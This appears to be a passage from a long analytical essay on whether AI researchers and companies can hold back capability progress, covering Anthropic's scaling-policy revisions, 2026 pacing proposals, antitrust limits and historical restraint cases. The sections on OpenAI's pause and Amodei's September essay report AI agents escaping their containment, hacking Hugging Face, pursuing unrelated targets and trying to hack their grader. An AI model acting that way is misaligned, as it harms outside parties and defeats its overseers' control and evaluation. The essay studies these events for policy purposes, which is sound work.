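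Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledged that the AI safety community often debates whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic believed it was, because later safety methods depended on it and better-behaved models could help with further safety research. The company also saw a benefit in the commercial value that troubles RLHF's critics, hoping that developers would invest more in safety if they saw that it made their models more valuable.

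In one essay, Anthropic sorted its own research into three categories. "Capabilities" meant making models better at any task, "alignment capabilities" meant developing methods for training them to behave well, and "alignment science" meant testing whether those methods worked. The categories overlap. Anthropic counted better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities work, but counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses such algorithms, as alignment work. It also listed Constitutional AI, a method that trains models against written principles with less human feedback, as alignment work, but in the same essay gave it as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

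Researchers who follow this norm therefore face the same problem as the flu virologists of 2011, who agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether a particular project broke it.

### What silence does to a community's reasoning

DaemonicSigil mainly objected that a community can't solve a problem if its members can't discuss large parts of it. To make advanced AI safe, people need some idea of how it will work and when it will arrive, and both questions involve capabilities. Speakers who come near a forbidden idea have to work around it or, more often, drop the thought. This slows the discussion and introduces errors, even on subjects that seem unrelated.

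DaemonicSigil did not want to abolish the norm and would not have published a design for a very powerful AI, but proposed ways for people to speak freely to a smaller audience. Researchers could run experiments without publishing them, or form trusted groups, as MIRI had. Outsiders could send ideas to such a group, with a working demonstration to discourage cranks. The forum could also restrict some posts to logged-in members, perhaps only those with high enough reputation scores.

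These remedies help people inside the group, but outsiders still cannot use or correct its reasoning. A closed group may also become confident in a mistake that an outsider would have noticed. Neither DaemonicSigil nor Soares measured how much research the silence slowed or how much danger it prevented.

Whether withholding an idea is worthwhile depends partly on who else already has it. If only a few safety researchers have thought of it, their silence may delay its use. If a frontier company's much larger staff already knows it, silence only keeps it from safety researchers outside the company. The second case has probably become more common as these companies have grown.

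### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic is the most important test of the norm against advancing capabilities, because its founders shared the worry about catastrophe and still chose to build frontier models. In 2019, several of them had worked on "scaling laws", research showing that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI.

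In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

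Holding Claude back was a sacrifice, at least in hindsight, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won a huge audience. But Anthropic wrote only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", not that it would always hold models back. It also said that safety research needed large models, so it planned to keep building them.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

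Some people came away from private conversations thinking the policy was much stricter. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online post, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post also says that this was never a hard public commitment.

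The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled something similar in the discussion of *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. After speaking with Amodei in October 2022, Gwern believed that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones. A comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* relays an employee's explanation that the company wanted to be near the front but not in the lead, to avoid accelerating a race.

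But another employee, who had looked into the company's strategy before joining, never had the impression that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art, and remembered a looser approach of thinking carefully about each release. In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic told investors it expected the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern thought this prediction was compatible with releasing only second-best models, since a company can keep its best one to itself. Another participant doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main rival.

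The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests, and called being at the frontier "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes". Most of the comparisons were with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, scored higher than Opus on every test for which both had results, as Anthropic partly acknowledged in a footnote. One critic thought the announcement was misleading because Anthropic had either exaggerated its model's lead or abandoned the restraint that people expected of it.

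Even critics could not point to a public promise to stay behind the frontier. Their evidence is that several well-connected people independently formed a similar impression, and that Anthropic did not correct it. These people were recalling private conversations, and may have heard a current plan as a permanent commitment. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* mostly accepted that senior staff had given this impression, but did not think Anthropic had broken its commitments on releasing models. In practice, Anthropic's later models routinely advanced the frontier.

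### A written promise to pause

By then Anthropic had adopted a different kind of restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which allowed it to advance the frontier of AI capabilities as long as its safety measures kept up. Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required stronger security and tighter controls on use than the one below. Anthropic placed its current models at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves.

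Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

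| Date | When Anthropic said it would pause or delay |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level |
| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, with more flexible tests and requirements |
| February 2026 | If it had a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them |
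| April 2026 | The same, but it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

Some of the revisions before 2026 loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could steal one and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users. Other revisions added requirements, including a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

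The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It has no firm commitment to delay in a close race with a careless rival.

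According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic added in April that it might pause in such cases too, but described that revision's changes as mostly clarifications.

### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's first argument is that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A cautious laboratory that falls far behind may therefore be researching the wrong systems. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will also require studying them.

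The company also says that its position has let it influence others. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that such policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's own policy also pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A company without frontier models would have had less chance to do any of this.

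Anthropic defends dropping the unilateral promise by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had also expected its safety thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models began passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results didn't prove serious danger either. Governments also moved slowly. Some of the protections Anthropic envisioned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, so keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely while its rivals went on.

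Some defenders add an argument about money. Investment in Anthropic might otherwise have gone to a company that cared less about safety.

### The critics' reply

Critics answer that every laboratory can use the same reasoning, so the race continues even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A company at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to move faster. The commenter on Anthropic's core views who relayed the employee's explanation added that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, was speeding up AI progress. A participant in the Claude 3 discussion doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it much harder for OpenAI to raise capital.

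They also think Anthropic has made poor use of the influence it gained. One critic commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if competition was forcing the company to give up measures needed for human survival, its leaders should say so loudly and tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender of the policy replied that publishing risk reports and inviting outside reviewers was already a way to build support for regulation.

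The sharpest dispute was about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

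Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but joined after it made the original commitments, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied that employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times and had urged him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on those promises.

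People could reasonably read Anthropic's promise as a firm commitment. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic advertised it as unilateral. In 2026 the company itself described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Anthropic had also reserved the right to change the policy, which supports those who read the promise as less binding.

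The strategic question is harder to answer, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The best evidence for its approach is its influence on other companies' policies. But if rivals followed Anthropic in committing to pause, they may also follow it in making that commitment conditional. Anthropic gave up its promise before it had been tested. The company wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen.

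### The rewards for relaxing the norm

Only a minority of people in AI support the norm, which weakens it. In the earlier example of five equally capable laboratories, when one stopped entirely, the expected wait grew from two years to only two and a half. Only the people who stop make sacrifices for that small delay. They give up income, access to the best models and a say in how their former colleagues use them.

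Those who relax the norm can gain all of these and can sincerely argue that accepting them is good for safety, so the norm can weaken without anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers who find the argument convincing join frontier companies, where their choices matter more and others notice them, while those who reject it stay outside and have less influence. In Bicchieri's terms, the community's most visible members then change what everyone else expects people to do.

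A company can benefit from the norm before relaxing it. One critic in the Claude 3 discussion argued that safety-conscious engineers were more likely to join a company they believed was not racing, and a defender agreed that Anthropic had benefited from that impression. Once a company has money and staff, it depends less on the goodwill that helped it grow. Another critic was astonished that people could discuss the 2026 policy at length without mentioning how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain if the company went public.

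The community has few ways left to punish such a company. During the Claude 3 dispute, someone asked a participant who reportedly shared research ideas with Anthropic whether the release would change that. The participant said they would probably stop for a while, but that Anthropic didn't need their ideas much.

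## The 2026 attempts to slow automated AI research

By April 2026 Anthropic had given up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Over the rest of the year, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI argued that the whole industry should slow down, and each company held back some of its work for a few weeks. They worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

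On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, without giving details, that the company promised to study how a credible slowdown might work and to help build the systems for one. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules, and neither company offered to slow down by itself.

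On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government testing of advanced models, including tests of their ability to automate research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

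In July, staff at several competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time", and therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

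The signatories' request was modest, because they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. None pledged to abstain from any kind of work, whereas the members of Berg's committee stopped their own experiments in 1974 when they asked colleagues to stop.

They explained that no company slows down alone because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Sutskever thought that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

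John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. In Bicchieri's terms, the statement created one of the two expectations that a norm requires. Anyone at a frontier company could see from it that many colleagues and rivals thought the industry ought to be able to slow down, but also that nobody expected anyone to go first. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The signatories could also have made personal pledges, such as refusing to work on automating research, without waiting for the government or their employers.

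### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI said in July that the world would at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". In August it paused much of its own model development for two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). It did so to strengthen its defences after a group of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

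OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason. Preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls "Critical". OpenAI said it was securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more research on alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company had moved resources to safety.

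OpenAI paused work in progress, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, but only after its agents had attacked another company. The pause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds to a visible failure than of whether it would give up promising research because of a predicted danger.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Two days later Bloomberg reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that OpenAI could slow down alongside other laboratories, though some of them might not agree. The same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two companies of racing ahead irresponsibly.

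### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

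Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them for such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show this behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

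His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promised its evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company is keeping to an agreement, but they do not slow research themselves.

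Within a day Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right". Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

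The second step proved harder. Altman later explained to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed for slowing down together. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

The case for slowing down depends partly on how much AI is already accelerating AI research, and the companies have given different answers.

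In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without help from AI.

Google DeepMind gave a much calmer account that October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

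In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts could both be right if progress gets harder as models improve and AI's help keeps the rate steady. A flat trend would then hide a large contribution from AI. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because both accounts come from the company. METR's figure is better evidence about Anthropic, but it doesn't show how fast DeepMind is moving.

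Senior DeepMind staff had supported pacing in July. Besides Legg, the signatories included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, who wrote that the world needs tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities before it has to use them. A laboratory that sees no acceleration has less reason to use such tools soon. It would also lose less by agreeing to limit automated research, because the automation had made little difference to its work.

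### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced several measures that apply at different stages of a model's life cycle. Some news reports conflated these measures.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, mainly so the company could protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

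Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement was a waiting period at Anthropic. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It describes this as an experiment. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between the two periods as a sign of pressure from investors to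 keep up in the AI race.

Anthropic also reassigned staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This may turn out to be the company's biggest sacrifice, because those people are scarce and the first group moved indefinitely. Amodei said the delay had also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

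None of this committed anyone to stopping if rivals kept going. Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made rough estimates of the measures' effects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low.

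The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The forecasters run the model with and without a restriction and compare when AI reaches certain milestones. They repeat this over a wide range of assumptions and report the median. For waiting periods they used two milestones, as the table shows.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
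|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay gains less time than a two-week wait partly because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can use the six weeks to improve their methods and apply them in January, so the model may arrive late but more capable.

The other reason is that the delay happens once, while the waiting period applies to each new model. Suppose each model makes research 25% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that the new one would have let them finish in 11.2 days (14 ÷ 1.25), so they lose 2.8 days. After five models they have lost 14 days. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, they would lose 7 days during every wait, so a waiting period slows research most when self-improvement is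 fastest.

These forecasts are uncertain, as Lifland says, and the table rests on optimistic assumptions about what Anthropic will achieve. The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment and only for models that advance the frontier.

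Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei was measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic in a close race, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gives the rest of the world. A company can give up much of its lead and barely postpone the danger, because its own research continues and so does everyone else's.

Lifland welcomed the essay but wanted much more. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei was open to such limits but preferred to block a new model until its safeguards were ready,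 because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

### The condemnation of Anthropic

Twelve days before the second essay, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publicised a statement calling on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates, co-founders of other AI companies and two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark said the company's executives warn the public about uncontrollable AI while privately going "pedal-to-the-metal" on self-improvement and presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage.

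The institute took some of its evidence from Anthropic's own filing to sell shares. According to the filing, Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and the company might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The institute also cited METR's finding and the weakening of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

This is good evidence that Anthropic was pursuing the kind of research it warned about. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that self-improvement had begun at Anthropic too. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on whether one accepts his reason for staying in the race. Aguirre does not accept it, and said that a company serious about human safety would stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and press for laws that made its competitors stop too.

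The criticism came from people who had once been Anthropic's natural allies. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading, and that Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz liked this mechanism, but pointed out that a company leading the race to the top also encourages others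 to race towards more powerful AI. He considered Anthropic's standards far too low to justify that.

### Commercial motives

Other sceptics thought the companies had financial reasons for slowing down. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. On this view, a shared slowdown would spare the companies some of that expense.

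After the November essay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators could also settle the question, since they can see the company's plans and may publish their findings.

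Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. The rise weakens the claim that investors punish any sign of caution, but it also makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. One morning's trading is poor evidence for either conclusion, particularly when the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

Commercial and safety motives can lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the November measures alone which mattered more. We would have clearer evidence if Anthropic extended the training delay while a rival was overtaking it. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

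### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Frontier companies compete, and the law treats an agreement between competitors very differently from a decision one of them makes alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic may delay its own model for almost any reason. But if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would delay, customers would lose competition that might have brought them better models sooner, and a court could treat the agreement much like a deal to limit production.

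Appealing to safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Courts can also infer an unwritten agreement from how companies behave, although similar behaviour alone is not enough.

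Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging". He asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would need to permit the discussions but not join them. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

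The companies can answer that saying an industry should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. OpenAI paused before Amodei's essay, after an accident of its own, and Anthropic set its own terms in November. The only promise Altman explicitly matched was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict what either company sells. But the suit still makes coordination riskier, because the most natural way for laboratories to convince each other that they will hold back is to exchange assurances, and a plaintiff would look for those assurances.

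Companies can reduce the risk by acting alone in public and hoping others follow, as Anthropic did with its waiting period. They can also ask for a law together, as the July statement did, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government.

A waiver may be hard to obtain. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Constantin points out that the European Union has no equivalent waiver. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

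### Towards formal rules

A law that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem and bind laboratories that did not want to slow down. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period to limit self-improvement, and a government power to control the pace of frontier development. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

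By then, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and the United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In late September, several heads of state called for international control of frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

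The most far-reaching attempt was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, was a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

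## What keeps restraint in place and which of those conditions AI meets

Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement is not yet law, so the pace of AI research still depends mostly on what companies and their staff choose to do. The earlier attempts at restraint in physics and biology differed in seven conditions that seem to have affected how well the restraint held. The table compares those attempts with frontier AI capability research on each condition.

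| | Fission papers, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 flu, 2011 | Embryo editing, 2015 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the line clear? | A committee decided | Yes | No | Yes, then blurred | For cells, not for precursors | No |
| Who can cross it? | A few laboratories | Several, soon many | Several | Probably many | Nobody yet | A handful of companies |
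| Can others see a crossing? | Yes, in print | Once published | Once announced | Perhaps not until a birth | Probably once published | After release, but not inside a company |
| Who controls the inputs? | Journals | Colleagues, then funders | Funders, who approved | Universities, but not private investors | Funders | Chip suppliers, investors, senior staff |
| Private gain from crossing | Credit | Small at first | Papers and grants | Small, but growing | Small so far | Very large |
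| Safer substitute | Delayed publication | Contained experiments | Disputed | Embryo testing | Chemical synthesis | Partial |
| Formal rules before the first known breach? | No | Yes | No | In some countries | Yes, for US federal funding | None on the pace of research |
| Result so far | Held | Held for seven months | Failed | One known breach | Untested | Delays of weeks |

The fission column describes the system Gregory Breit ran from 1940, not the failed plan of 1939.

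Five past cases cannot prove which conditions cause restraint to hold. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so many explanations fit the five cases. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, there is no market for one, and chemists have another way to make mirror molecules, so we can't tell from that case which of these facts matters most. The cases are also famous ones, so a field whose members had quietly avoided a dangerous experiment for fifty years would probably not be in the table.

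Larger collections have their own bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. Such a collection can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because it leaves out the people who went ahead.

### Technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. She was responding to the many people who worried about AI but had long dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000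 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace also disputes that coordination requires a treaty signed by everyone. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because it is "not done". Norms about acceptable speech can survive even when few people agree with the reasons for them, because people fear being condemned if they don't condemn violations. She argues that if enough people came to see dangerous AI research as shameful, others would avoid it even if they didn't share the worry. She points out that countries with very different cultures have adopted similar limits on human genetic modification without an explicit agreement.

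Kempner's interviews showed that this kind of stigma exists. But someone who gives up Victorian dress loses very little, while AI researchers would be giving up some of the best-paid and most admired work in the world. The sacrifice in Grace's medical examples is closer to the one AI researchers would face, but the restraint in those cases came largely from regulators who could forbid a trial.

Matthijs Maas collected a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such decisions are because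 weapons that nobody built get little attention. When people do notice one, they often assume it would never have worked.

Maas's list is better evidence that technologies aren't inevitable than that conscience can stop them. Many of the projects ended because of cost, political infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion behind only a few. He also names conditions that aided restraint in the past and that AI lacks or meets only weakly: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, a single institution in control of the technology, and public aversion. He wrote this in August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, the profits along the way have grown enormously. Public aversion may have grown too, given the protests outside Anthropic's office.

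### A line that people can state

Berg's letter named the experiments to defer, and as far as anyone knows, all researchers complied. The flu virologists of 2011 had only an unwritten rule against making a more virulent pathogen, and could sincerely believe that their work was an exception. Embryo editing offers evidence both for and against the value of clear rules. He Jiankui ignored the fairly clear 2015 statement, but the vaguer criteria of 2017 made it harder for the people around him to say that he was breaking a rule.

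The fission case suggests that a good procedure can replace a clear line. Nobody could have listed in advance which papers would help a bomb project, so editors sent the doubtful ones to Breit's group. The Partnership on AI proposed a similar procedure for conference papers, but it would be harder to apply to companies that decide for themselves what to publish.

In AI, people disagree even about which research advances capabilities, as the argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback showed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that AI facilities can also be hard to tell apart. Anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

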